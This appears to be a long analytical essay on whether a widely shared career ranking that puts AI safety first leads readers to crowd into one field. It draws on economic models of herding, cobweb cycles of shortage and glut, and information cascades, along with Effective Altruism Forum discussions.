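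Some economic models support this view. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. On that basis, each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of the model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

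*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts actual spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to zero per cent of global GDP and calls the underinvestment "colossal". That conclusion reflects the heavy weight its model gives to extinction. In the baseline case, advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, but society should still develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

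If each of McAleese's 1,100 full-time equivalents cost roughly $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the total would be $550 million. One per cent of American GDP alone is about $300 billion, more than 500 times as much. Even if the models' estimates were ten times too high, they would still favour a much larger field.

They are less useful for deciding how many people should join this year. Much of the extra money could go to computing or security instead of salaries, and Jones's higher figure depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured. A field can also be far too small and still have no room for more beginners, just as a hospital with half the doctors it needs may have nobody free to train new ones. The reply is therefore a good argument for ranking AI first, but a weaker one for advising any particular reader to enter the field now.

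## The case that a shared ranking defeats itself

Critics of problem rankings argue that even when a ranking is accurate, advice that is right for any one reader can become wrong when enough readers follow it. Each person has only one career, so if readers all choose the top problem, too few people may work on the others.

### One career per person

Karthik Tadepalli made this argument in an August 2022 comment on *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post by freedomandutility. Tadepalli imagined a community that gives AI a 30% chance of being the best area to work in, biosecurity, animal welfare and global development 20% each, and something else 10%. Leaving personal fit aside, Tadepalli thought careers should be divided in the same proportions. But if all members share this estimate and each tries to do the most good, they will all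 choose AI.

Other commenters doubted that the probability people give to a problem being the most important translates into the share of people who work on it. Joseph Bloom pointed out that if everyone thought one problem was 99% likely to be the most important, or even 95%, they would all work on it. Even a central body that assigned people to problems would have no obvious reason to send exactly 1% of them elsewhere.

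Bloom is right that the ideal share of people working on a problem doesn't automatically equal the probability that the problem is the best one. The two are equal if returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours thinks most plausible, and if each problem would matter equally if it turned out to be the best. If returns didn't diminish at all, everyone should work on the problem most likely to be the best, and Tadepalli's objection would fail.

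The argument also assumes that readers choose without seeing what others choose. If they chose one at a time and knew how many people worked on each problem, being unable to split their careers between problems would do no harm. Newcomers would join AI until the next person could do more good in biosecurity, and then some would go there instead. 80,000 Hours designs its ranking for this kind of choice, but the ranking may not hold for thousands of people who read it in the same month.

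### How much good a community loses

An example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose the value of all the work on a problem is *a* × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of people working on it, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* is larger for problems that are bigger or easier to solve. The next person adds about *a*/*n* units of good. The table gives invented figures for three problems before and after 300 new people arrive.

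| Problem | *a* | People now | Next person adds, now | Next person adds, if all 300 join A | Next person adds, after the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 100 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The correct ranking at the start is A, B, C. If all 300 people follow it to the top, A drops to last place.

The best split is the one in which the next person would add the same amount everywhere. This happens when the numbers of people are proportional to the values of *a*, in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. With 550 people in total, A should have 330, B 165 and C 55, so 230 of the newcomers should join A, 65 B and 5 C.

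| Case | Gain if everyone heads for A | Gain from the best split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 newcomers | 416 | 416 | none |
| 300 newcomers | 832 | 876 | 5% |
| 3,000 newcomers | 2,060 | 2,653 | 22% |
| 300 newcomers, but A has room for only 100 | 416 | 761 | 45% |

The first 100 newcomers should all join A, because each of them does at least as much good there as in B. If 300 all join A, the community loses only 5%, since most of them belonged in A anyway and the rest still do some good there. Even if 3,000 people join a field of 100, the loss is less than a quarter.

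The loss is much larger when A can't put everyone to work. In the last row, A's employers, managers and funders can find useful work for only 100 new people (its absorption capacity), so the other 200 stay idle. The best plan would have sent about 162 of those 200 to B and 38 to C.

That comparison is a little unfair because it assumes B and C have unlimited room. Even if no field could more than double, though, the best plan would gain 693 units, and the loss would be 40%. The result depends far more on what people do when they can't get into A. If all 200 of them moved to B, the total gain would be 745, only 2% below the best plan without that limit on growth. A shared ranking can therefore work quite well if people try the fields in order, but badly if they keep waiting for a place at the top.

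Software that recommends jobs can produce the same crowding. *ReCon* (2023) illustrates this with four job seekers and four jobs. If the software puts the same two jobs at the top of everyone's list and everyone applies to just those two, those jobs get four applications each and the other two get none.

### The El Farol bar problem

Economists have long studied situations in which a belief becomes false because everyone acts on it. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) bases a well-known example on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week 100 people decide whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 turn up, and would rather be at home if more do. They can't consult each other, and know only how many people came in past weeks.

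Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong here, because all 100 people go to the bar if they expect a quiet night, and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

Arthur simulated what happens when people forecast in different ways. The program had several dozen simple rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago". Each simulated person got a random handful and acted on whichever had recently been most accurate. Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, although the rules in use kept changing.

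This shows that people can divide themselves up sensibly without anyone in charge, but only if they don't all think alike. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all pick the same rule, because they had seen the same attendance figures, and make the same choice, so the bar would be either full or empty. A ranking that everyone reads and trusts could have a similar effect.

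The comparison with careers is imperfect in two ways. In Arthur's model, a bar with 61 people is a failure, whereas a slightly overcrowded field still benefits a little from each newcomer. But people in the model can correct a bad choice the following Thursday, while someone who retrains for a new field may not learn for years that it has filled up.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

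A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can try to allow for it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked when a public prediction can still come true after people respond to it. Herbert Simon studied the same question for election forecasts that year.

They found that such a prediction exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Suppose the 100 people who might go to the bar differ in how much they mind crowds. A forecast of 0 brings all 100, and each extra person in the forecast keeps one more at home, so a forecast of 50 brings 50 people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the general proof with a drawing. An unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right must cross the diagonal at some point, and there the forecast equals the outcome.

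Arthur's bar breaks the continuity condition because attendance jumps from 100 to zero as the forecast passes 60, so no forecast below or above 60 comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites some critics' view that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

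A correct prediction can be hard to find even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves without assuming continuity that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if people react in jumps. The forecaster does this by choosing some forecasts at random and learning from repeated rounds. But Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be useless. At the bar, a forecaster could announce 59 in about 60% of weeks, which would bring everyone, and 61 in the rest, which would keep everyone away. Forecasts and attendance would both average about 60, but every forecast would be wrong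 by more than 40 people.

The method is also a poor fit for career advice because it needs many rounds. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many rounds, and an organisation that revises its list every year or so would need decades to complete enough.

### Why the answer is a set of shares

A ranking that accounts for its followers' choices would have to remain correct after they acted on it. If 300 newcomers all choose the top item, no order of A, B and C meets that condition. If A is first, the next person's contribution there falls to 1.5, which is lower than in B or C. If B is first, it falls to 0.75, and if C is first, to about 0.3. Swapping the top two items sends all 300 people somewhere else, so choices change in jumps, much as they do in response to the forecast at the bar.

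A set of shares can change by one person at a time, so it can remain correct when people follow it. If 230 newcomers go to A, 65 to B and 5 to C, nobody could do more good by moving. The next person would add the same amount on every problem, so there would be no ranking to publish. Readers wouldn't need to know who else was choosing. If each reader picked a problem by lottery, with the odds set by the shares, chance variation would reduce the community's total good by less than one unit out of 876 on average.

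80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion in its guide to coordination. It says that once a community has spread out properly, extra work will be about equally valuable across several areas, but that until then the top areas remain the best choice. It thinks its own community probably isn't there yet. The guide gives a rough division of people among problems, with 40% on the most effective one. This argument supports setting shares like these, but the main problem list doesn't include any.

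Shares also have a weakness, because the right split depends on how many people follow it. Suppose an adviser publishes the split for 300 newcomers and only 50 people act on it. All 50 should have gone to A, and by splitting up they do about 7% less good than they could have. That is a larger loss than when all 300 crowd into A.

An adviser could avoid most of this by publishing the ideal share of all workers for each problem, counting those already there as well as newcomers. In the example, the ideal is 60% on A, 30% on B and 10% on C, however many newcomers arrive. The actual shares at the start are 40%, 40% and 20%, so readers can see that only A is short of people. As A fills up, later readers can see the gap closing. The adviser would need current headcounts, which hardly exist for AI safety, and would have to count people who are still training.

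### Readers who don't want to be where everyone else is

Whether a prediction defeats itself also depends on what people want. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and savers who join a bank run are trackers.

In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise expectations that turn out to be wrong. If there are enough hermits, a public forecast can be correct whenever a private one could be, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the public forecast, it can come true even though a private forecast of the same event would have been wrong.

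People entering AI safety probably want both to fill a gap and to have colleagues, mentors and an established career path. The first motive leads people to avoid a crowded field, but the second may lead them to prefer one. If people with the second motive believe a forecast that AI safety will grow, they can make it come true by joining, but that growth would not show that the newcomers were doing much good.

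### What might keep readers apart

The most common reply to Tadepalli's argument is that people differ in what they are good at, which Tadepalli also considers the main force against herding. In the example, the next person adds twice as much in A as in B and three times as much as in C. A reader should therefore choose B if they would be more than twice as productive there as in A, or C if they would be more than three times as productive. Differences this large are plausible, given how widely 80,000 Hours thinks performance varies within a field. They would also smooth out the jumps, because readers would leave A gradually as it filled.

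For something like the best split, about 70 of the 300 newcomers would need such an advantage outside A and have to know it before choosing. Their talents would also have to vary in the right way. Tadepalli doubts they would, because a movement that mainly attracts programmers will send a disproportionate number of people into AI even if everyone follows their talents.

Todd recommends comparative advantage for dividing up a community, but it is less useful to readers who choose separately. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* concludes that comparative advantage matters when a community is coordinating closely to fill a limited number of positions, and that otherwise people should do whatever seems to have the highest impact at the margin.

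Another reply is that readers disagree with the list. Disagreement does spread people out, as in Arthur's simulation, but only if it changes their first choice. Readers who think A is barely better than B will all still choose A, so telling them how uncertain the ranking is may do little to spread them out. They would have to reach different conclusions, and their errors would have to be reasonably independent, which is less likely if they all learned about the problems from the same source.

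#### Disagreement and free-riding

People who disagree about values may work on different problems and still divide their efforts badly. *Effective altruism and free riding* (Sbehmer, 2020) gives the example of two donors with $1,000 each. One values AI safety 50% more than work on climate change, and the other values nature conservation 50% more than work on climate change. Neither sees much value in the other's favourite. If both give to their favourites, each gets as much value as from $1,500 of climate work. Each would get a third more if they both gave to climate work, because it would then receive $2,000.

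Sbehmer argues that the standard method for choosing causes in effective altruism recommends free-riding, or benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it. People who follow the method judge problems by their own values and avoid those that already have plenty of support. Many of them care about climate change, for example, but leave it to others because it isn't neglected. Sbehmer doesn't claim that this is always wrong, since it may be the best response if everyone else is doing the same. A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that its advice covered coordination and compromise, but acknowledged that it had treated them as an "advanced" topic when they perhaps belonged at the start.

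Free-riding differs from herding. It leaves too few people working on problems that many groups care about somewhat, and it disappears when everyone has the same values, which is when herding is most likely.

The donors in the example also gain from cooperating only because each values their favourite cause less than twice as much as climate work. Above that ratio, each would do better by giving separately. 80,000 Hours thinks the gaps between its top problems and many familiar causes are far larger than that, so on its own estimates the gain would often vanish. In reply to a similar objection, Sbehmer said that people with such different priorities could still waste a lot of effort trying to win over each other's supporters. The free-riding argument is therefore weak against someone who accepts 80,000 Hours' estimates, and much stronger against someone who thinks the leading problems are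 close in value.

#### How few followers would be few enough

The simplest reply is that most readers never act on the list. That reply works only if the number who do is also small compared with the size of the field they enter.

If returns are logarithmic and the next person would do twice as much good in the top field as on the second problem, the top field can double in size before newcomers should start going elsewhere. With a tenfold difference, it can grow tenfold, which would leave room for almost 10,000 more people in AI safety, based on the count of 1,100. A large gap between the first two problems is therefore the best defence of sending many people into the same field, but 80,000 Hours publishes no estimate of that gap.

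The rule covers only the field's eventual size, though, and not how many newcomers it can put to work in a year.

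## The case that advice produces cycles of shortage and glut

Advice to join a field can fail because of timing, even if the field has room for many more people in the long run. An adviser announces a shortage and readers start training, but by the time they finish, there may be too many of them. The next readers hear how hard it is to find a job and stay away, which brings the shortage back. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after its shape on a graph of supply and demand. They first studied it in farming.

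### From farm prices to professions

A farmer decides how many pigs to breed long before selling them. If pork is expensive this year, many farmers breed more pigs, and the price drops when all those pigs reach the market at once. Farmers then breed fewer pigs, and the price rises again. This cycle can continue for years even without bad weather or war.

*Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023) reports that three economists worked out the theory separately in 1930. One of them, Umberto Ricci, applied it to another economist's estimates for American potatoes. In those estimates, when the price rises by one unit, buyers want 0.702 units less and farmers grow 0.801 units more the next season. The price then has to fall by 0.801/0.702, or about 1.14 units, for the larger crop to sell. A price 10% too high is therefore followed by one about 11% too low and then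 one 13% too high, and the swings double roughly every five seasons. Ricci also showed that slightly different estimates would make the swings die out.

Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, brought together the possible cases, in which swings grow, shrink or repeat at the same size. Ezekiel also extended the theory to longer delays in supply and cautioned that not every commodity cycle is a cobweb.

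The same reasoning applies to a profession that takes *L* years to train for. If *N*(*t*) is the number of people who finish training in year *t*, and *W*(*t*) is the salary employers offer them, the model has two equations:

- Demand: *W*(*t*) = *a* − *b* × *N*(*t*). Employers offer less when more people finish training.
- Supply: *N*(*t*) = *c* + *d* × *W*(*t* − *L*). More people finish if the salary was high when they started.

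Substituting the demand equation into the supply equation gives a simple rule for *x*(*t*), the difference between the number who finish and the number at which the market would settle:

*x*(*t*) = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *L*), where *k* = *b* × *d*

The minus sign turns each shortage into a glut and each glut into a shortage. The swings die out if *k* is less than 1, repeat if it equals 1 and grow if it is greater than 1. *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* gives the classical form of this condition, which is that the market settles if demand is more elastic than supply. Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price.

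### A field with 200 posts a year

The cycle doesn't depend on salaries. Suppose a field has 200 posts to fill each year and training takes two years. This year only 100 people are ready, and an adviser announces a shortage of 100. The usual 200 people start training, plus *k* more for each person missing.

| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 short | 100 short | 100 short |
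| After 2 years | 50 too many | 100 too many | 120 too many |
| After 4 years | 25 short | 100 short | 144 short |
| After 6 years | about 13 too many | 100 too many | 173 too many |

In the last column, the next shortage would be larger than 200, so nobody would start training. The field would then alternate between 240 people too many and no new people. The example also assumes that people who don't get a post leave the field immediately. If they kept applying, gluts would last longer, but some of them could fill posts in the next shortage.

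A small field with a large audience could easily have a high *k*, because each reader sees the announcement but not the other readers responding to it. Nobody has measured *k* for AI safety.

80,000 Hours' own *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains the cobweb model, describes the cycle among engineers, and recommends looking at a profession's average earnings over many years instead of its current salary. Averaging also shrinks the swings in the example. Suppose the field was in balance before the shortage, and readers with a *k* of 1.2 respond to the average of the last two gaps. Then the shortage of 100 leads to gluts of 60 and 24, a shortage of 50, and smaller swings after that. But AI safety is too new to have a long record to average.

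### Freeman's engineers and lawyers

The economist Richard Freeman tested the model on American professions in the 1970s. His main article on engineers, *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), covers 1948 to 1972. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, explains the method and repeats the analysis with later data.

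One of Freeman's equations predicts how many first-year students choose engineering from engineers' starting salaries, pay in other professions and earlier enrolment. Another predicts starting salaries from the number of new graduates, spending on research and development, and the output of durable goods. Freeman combined the two, so that enrolment depends directly on the size of the latest graduating class. If the cobweb model is right, a large graduating class should reduce new enrolment, and Freeman found that it did. In an earlier version covering 1948 to 1967, each equation accounted for about 90% of the variation.

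Syverson could not reproduce that earlier version well, probably because the data from just after the war were poor. For 1948 to 1972, however, Syverson got nearly the same results as Freeman, and then re-estimated the model with data up to 1984. The table shows the main turning points in enrolment and the last year in the data.

| Year | First-year engineering students | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
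| 1950 | 30,100 | 37,863 |
| 1957 | 78,757 | 79,566 |
| 1962 | 64,707 | 65,664 |
| 1965 | 79,872 | 83,717 |
| 1973 | 51,925 | 59,251 |
| 1982 | 115,303 | 106,976 |
| 1986 | 99,238 | 96,067 |

Only the 1986 estimate is a true forecast, and it was about 3% too low. The size of the student population does not explain the swings. The number of 18-year-old men grew throughout the slump of the early 1970s, and adding total college enrolment to the model made little difference.

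Although the cobweb model fits well, changes in demand from outside the profession probably started most of the swings, and the training delay then prolonged them. For 1948 to 1972, R&D spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in starting salaries, and the slump in enrolment followed cuts in federal research budgets. The turning points are also three to nine years apart, whereas a pure cobweb with a four-year degree would turn about every four years.

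Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply of Educated Labor*, describes the fluctuations in engineering as "stable and dampened", so *k* is below 1 and only a large shock would produce a large glut. This may be partly because students respond gradually to changes in pay. A 1% rise in a profession's pay typically increases the number of people entering it by less than 1% in the first year, but by 3% to 4% in the long run if the higher pay lasts.

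Freeman also studied lawyers, in *Legal Cobwebs* (1975). According to Little's *The Market for Lawyers in British Columbia* (1989), Freeman found that law school enrolment, relative to the number of arts graduates, took four to five years to fall from peak to trough. This is somewhat longer than an American law degree, and roughly what a cobweb would produce. Freeman acknowledged that the business cycle might also be responsible.

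Another economist, Peter Pashigian, doubted that cobweb cycles mattered much in law, because law graduates can take other jobs when legal work pays badly. Pashigian also argued that if students kept making the same mistake, law schools could profit from it, but they had not done so. Little tested both economists' models on British Columbia from 1951 to 1983. Freeman's model did better, and the results for Pashigian's contradicted the theory behind it. But Little concluded that the market corrected itself after about four years and that there was no need to limit the number of law students.

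The delay can be much longer in academic careers. The blog post *Cobwebs on law professor market* (2012) summarises research by Christoph Engel and Hanjo Hamann on Germany, where becoming a law professor takes six to nine years of further work after a doctorate. Vacancies attract people to this route, and about eight years later there are too many candidates.

### Whether students look ahead

The cobweb model assumes that people expect today's conditions to last. Freeman cites surveys in which students knew how salaries compared across fields and how they had recently changed, but knowing current salaries is different from forecasting future ones.

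Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, argue that engineering students do look ahead. The US National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of their model, which has four parts:

- Engineers' pay depends on the total number of engineers and on demand for their work.
- The number of new students depends on expected future earnings in engineering, the appeal of other professions and the previous year's intake.
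- The number of engineers equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus those who join.
- Students base their expectations on earnings over a whole career, giving less weight to distant years.

In this model, fewer newcomers enter engineering school when many people are already enrolled, even while salaries are still high. In the example with 200 posts, students who looked ahead would see that the field would need 200 people in two years, and about 200 would start training. The shortage would last until they finished, but no glut would follow.

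Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about how students form expectations: from current wages alone (as in the cobweb model), from past wages, from future wages, and from a mixture of past and future wages. They concluded that students look ahead at least partly, so enrolment should fluctuate less than the cobweb model predicts. Majumdar and Shimmotsu, in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, applied the model to Canadian engineers and scientists and found broad support for it.

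Both theories predict that more students will enrol when demand rises, so swings in enrolment can't show which is right. Syverson points out that Freeman's equation for new students closely resembles Pashigian's, although Pashigian assumed that students make no systematic mistakes. A better test is whether people keep enrolling when a profession still pays well but many others are already training for it. In a cobweb they do, whereas people who look ahead hold back.

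Forecasting errors can also help identify a cobweb. People who use all the available information still make mistakes, but those mistakes follow no pattern. In a cobweb, people expect too much after every shortage and too little after every glut. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) concludes that nobody has definitively established whether systematic errors or a series of unpredictable shocks better explain price cycles in general.

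Laboratory markets support the view that people learn. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2006) had people forecast prices in a market where, as with farm goods, higher forecasts led to lower prices, and prices quickly settled. But people choose a career only a few times, so they get much less practice, and each new group of students starts without the last group's experience.

Looking ahead also helps only if the future is predictable. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, give the example of petroleum engineers. Until 2008, official American forecasts predicted that employment would fall. After oil prices rose, the forecast for 2012 to 2022 was 26% growth, but once prices fell, the forecast for 2014 to 2024 was only 10%. The number of degrees awarded each year more than quintupled between 2003 and 2015, while the number of jobs fell from 38,500 in 2012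 to 35,100 in 2014. Graduates could have studied the forecasts carefully and still been unlucky. Lynn and colleagues also warn that a severe glut can put off the next generation and cause a real shortage later.

For engineers with a four-year degree, the evidence suggests that cycles are mild and that students look ahead to some extent. The case for cobweb cycles is stronger where training takes longer. At the workshop where Rosen presented the earlier model, participants doubted that it would work as well for people with doctorates, because the delays are longer and turning points show up in the statistics only years later.

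### The rush into AI research and operations work

Readers of 80,000 Hours noticed something like the start of a cobweb in 2018, and one described it on the Effective Altruism Forum after attending a conference in the Netherlands that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had long said that a lack of suitable people was the main limit on its hiring. Other AI research groups agreed, and 80,000 Hours recommended AI research as a top career. The reader was surprised by how many people at the conference planned to go into AI research, including some leaving unrelated subjects for a master's degree in machine learning.

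The same thing then seemed to happen with operations work (running an organisation's finances, hiring, offices and events). 80,000 Hours had identified a shortage of operations managers and quickly published articles and podcasts about it. The reader heard that an operations workshop at a London conference was so full that the organisers had to add a room.

Many of these people would need years to become useful, and the shortage would last until they did. The reader feared that if 80,000 Hours kept recommending the same careers in the meantime, large numbers of people would arrive just after the field had filled its posts. Other problems were attracting hardly anyone. Of more than a hundred early-career people the reader had met, only one was committed to improving how institutions make decisions, which 80,000 Hours also recommended at the time.

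80,000 Hours had advised about a thousand students, so the reader thought it must know more than anyone about where people were heading, and wanted it to publish that information. People could then look for what the post called "neglected neglected areas", where few others were even in training. The reader saw the problem as a sign of the organisation's success and assumed its staff had already thought about it.

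An adviser at 80,000 Hours replied that it was a good thought, having been excited about a similar project for a month or two early the previous year. Staff had also discussed adding a question to the annual survey of people in effective altruism, but the survey team had run out of time and space. The adviser gave several reasons for not simply publishing the organisation's own figures:

- People who ask for advice may not be typical of the wider community.
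- Knowing how many people are heading for a field answers only a small part of the question, which is how much good one more person would do there.
- The figures would be hard to interpret without a large project involving many difficult judgements.
- In the past, inadequate data from 80,000 Hours had led people in the wrong direction.

The adviser added that 80,000 Hours already considered how neglected a career was likely to be in the next few years. It believed AI policy and technical safety could each take many more people before returns diminished much, so training for them should be worthwhile even if many other readers did the same.

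Another commenter thought figures with clear warnings would usually be better than none, but accepted that readers might trust anything from 80,000 Hours too much and suggested that someone else could publish them. The adviser was right that a headcount alone can't show where the next person is most useful, but people were already choosing careers on even less information, such as how full a workshop was. This doesn't establish whether publishing better figures would spread readers out.

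The post is good evidence of a rush, but not of the glut the reader expected to follow. A full workshop shows that people were interested in operations work, but not how many of them trained for it or failed to find a job. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer labelled technical safety research as a key bottleneck, as the reader's theory would predict, although there could be other reasons. But it did give that label to scaling organisations, which is closely related to operations work. Either the 2018 rush was too small to end the shortage, or employers mainly lacked experienced managers, and beginners couldn't replace them.

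Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments shouldn't subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than students and employers do. By the same reasoning, an adviser who announces a shortage needs that advantage too. 80,000 Hours probably knew more than its readers about what employers wanted, but it had only a partial view of how many people were already on their way into the field.

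### From earning to give to "talent gaps"

80,000 Hours had overcorrected before, on a larger scale. Its early emphasis on earning to give left many people thinking that effective altruism was mostly about donating. To counter this, it began to stress that the movement had "talent gaps" and needed people to work directly on the problems it was trying to solve.

Some readers also took this message too far. In 2019 a writer who was about to join the staff of 80,000 Hours explained on the Forum how the organisation might have contributed. Some readers decided that earning to give was a bad choice for almost everyone. Others took "talent gaps" to mean that any capable person could easily get a job at an effective altruism organisation, when employers actually lacked people with particular skills. Todd had published a clarification in November 2018, in which he preferred the term "skill bottlenecks",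 but the misunderstanding was already widespread. Early in 2019, another Forum post drew attention to how hard these jobs were to get.

The episode resembles a cobweb cycle because the correction went too far and its effects took time to appear. But part of the cause was different. 80,000 Hours was speaking both to the general public, who still associated the movement with donating, and to close followers, who heard the correction repeatedly. The same message could be too weak for the public and too strong for the followers.

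A critic in another Forum discussion considered how such changes affect people who follow the advice. Someone might spend five to ten years preparing for operations work and then find the field so crowded that most applicants fail. That person might be left with worse options than if they had never read the advice. The critic also pointed to 80,000 Hours' change of mind about management consulting.

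One reply in the discussion is that if a career is less neglected in ten years, this will be because people took the advice, and the world will be better for it. This is a strong defence of the advice as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who finishes training after the jobs have been filled.

### Where AI safety differs from engineering

In Freeman's model, a glut lowers starting salaries, which encourages employers to hire more people and discourages students from enrolling. This mechanism is much weaker in AI safety, where grantmakers pay for many of the posts and the number of jobs depends heavily on their budgets. Biomedical research in the United States is a closer comparison. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that the numbers of people starting and completing doctorates responded to the job market at enrolment, but also closely followed the number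 of training and research places paid for by the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder. A funder can soften a glut in AI safety by creating posts when there are many good applicants. It can also cause one by cutting budgets while people are still training, as the American government did with engineering around 1970.

A ranking also differs from a salary, which usually falls as a profession fills up. AI has stayed first on the 80,000 Hours list even though the field has grown. If the ranking never changes, the model predicts no cycle. Readers keep entering the field, and if they outnumber the jobs, a permanent queue forms. Announcements about particular shortages change more often, so they are more likely than the main ranking to cause cycles.

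Training for AI safety can also be short, since someone with a suitable background may need only a course and a fellowship lasting a few months. In the simple model, a shorter delay makes the swings pass faster without making them smaller, but it also leaves less time for conditions to change before people finish training. According to an appendix on engineers from the National Academies, a market settles faster when people can enter it without lengthy training. Since 1990, for example, more temporary visas for skilled workers have let the number of engineers in the United States adjust within about a year. Experienced programmers and civil servants who change fields could likewise help the AI safety workforce adjust quickly. Cycles are more likely in jobs that require a doctorate or years of experience leading research.

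Growing demand may matter most. Syverson points out that demand that rises every year can absorb each larger class of graduates without a glut. Suppose the field with 200 posts grows by 25% a year, which is close to McAleese's estimates for AI safety. After two years it has about 312 posts. With a *k* of 1.2, 320 people finish training, so the glut is about 8 people instead of 120. But if growth stops while they are training, for instance because AI systems take over junior work, the 320 people will compete for 200 posts.

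## The case that a shared source spreads shared mistakes

Relying on one ranking would be risky even if every field had room for everyone who wanted to join. If 80,000 Hours has overlooked a problem or misjudged how soon AGI will arrive, everyone who trusts the list makes the same mistake. People who work out their own priorities also make mistakes, but different ones, so at least a few will probably work on whatever the others have missed.

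### Information cascades

A whole crowd can copy one person's mistake even when everyone in it reasons well. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Each has also had an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A.

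The second person can tell that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels out the second person's own tip for B, leaving only A's slight advantage, so the second person also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from this choice, because the second would have chosen A whatever their tip was. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and chooses A too. All 100 people end up at A, even though their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

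If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that. People who join the crowd keep useful information from everyone who chooses after them, a harm Banerjee calls a "herd externality."

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, a cascade starts when someone's best choice is to copy earlier people regardless of their own information. The model does not assume that people want to fit in or fear standing out.

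Suppose people choose one after another between two world problems that seem equally promising at the start. Each person has done private research, which points to the better problem two times in three. They can see earlier people's choices but not their research, and they follow their own research when the evidence is tied.

- The first person follows their own research, and so does the second, who at worst faces a tie.
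- If the first two choose the same problem, the third copies them even if their own research disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice and copies too, as does everyone after that.
- If the first two choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third person starts afresh.

The first two people are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. A split only restarts the process, so the probability that everyone ends up copying a mistake is:

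(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

There is a 96% chance that the copying has started by the tenth choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is tied, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2/7.

A vote gives a very different result if people cast their ballots without seeing anyone else's.

| Independent voters | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
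| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 11 | 12% |
| 101 | 0.03% |

Ten thousand people copying one another are therefore about as reliable as a vote among five people. The thousands of people entering AI safety are weak evidence if most of them were following the others, though a newcomer may take their number as strong evidence.

### How a published ranking differs

80,000 Hours staff read research, ask advisers and publish their reasons, so their list should be a more reliable guide than copying other people's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the information behind them. When the information is visible, it keeps accumulating even if people act against it, so enough contrary evidence eventually changes what they do. According to a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), the shared belief then gets arbitrarily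 close to the truth.

Readers who follow a ranking repeat its mistakes. Suppose a ranking identifies the better of two problems 90% of the time, while a reader researching alone does so two times in three. If 1,000 readers rely on their own research, about 667 of them choose the better problem. If they all follow the ranking, the average rises to 900, but one time in ten all 1,000 choose the worse problem.

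Following the ranking is clearly the better bet for each reader. But if everyone follows it and it is wrong, nobody works on the better problem, so nobody can report how promising it is. Banerjee finds the same danger in a model with a very large number of options, only one of which pays off. Somebody will find that option if enough people follow their own information, but if they watch one another, there is some chance that nobody will, however many people there are.

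### Who shapes the list and who pays for it

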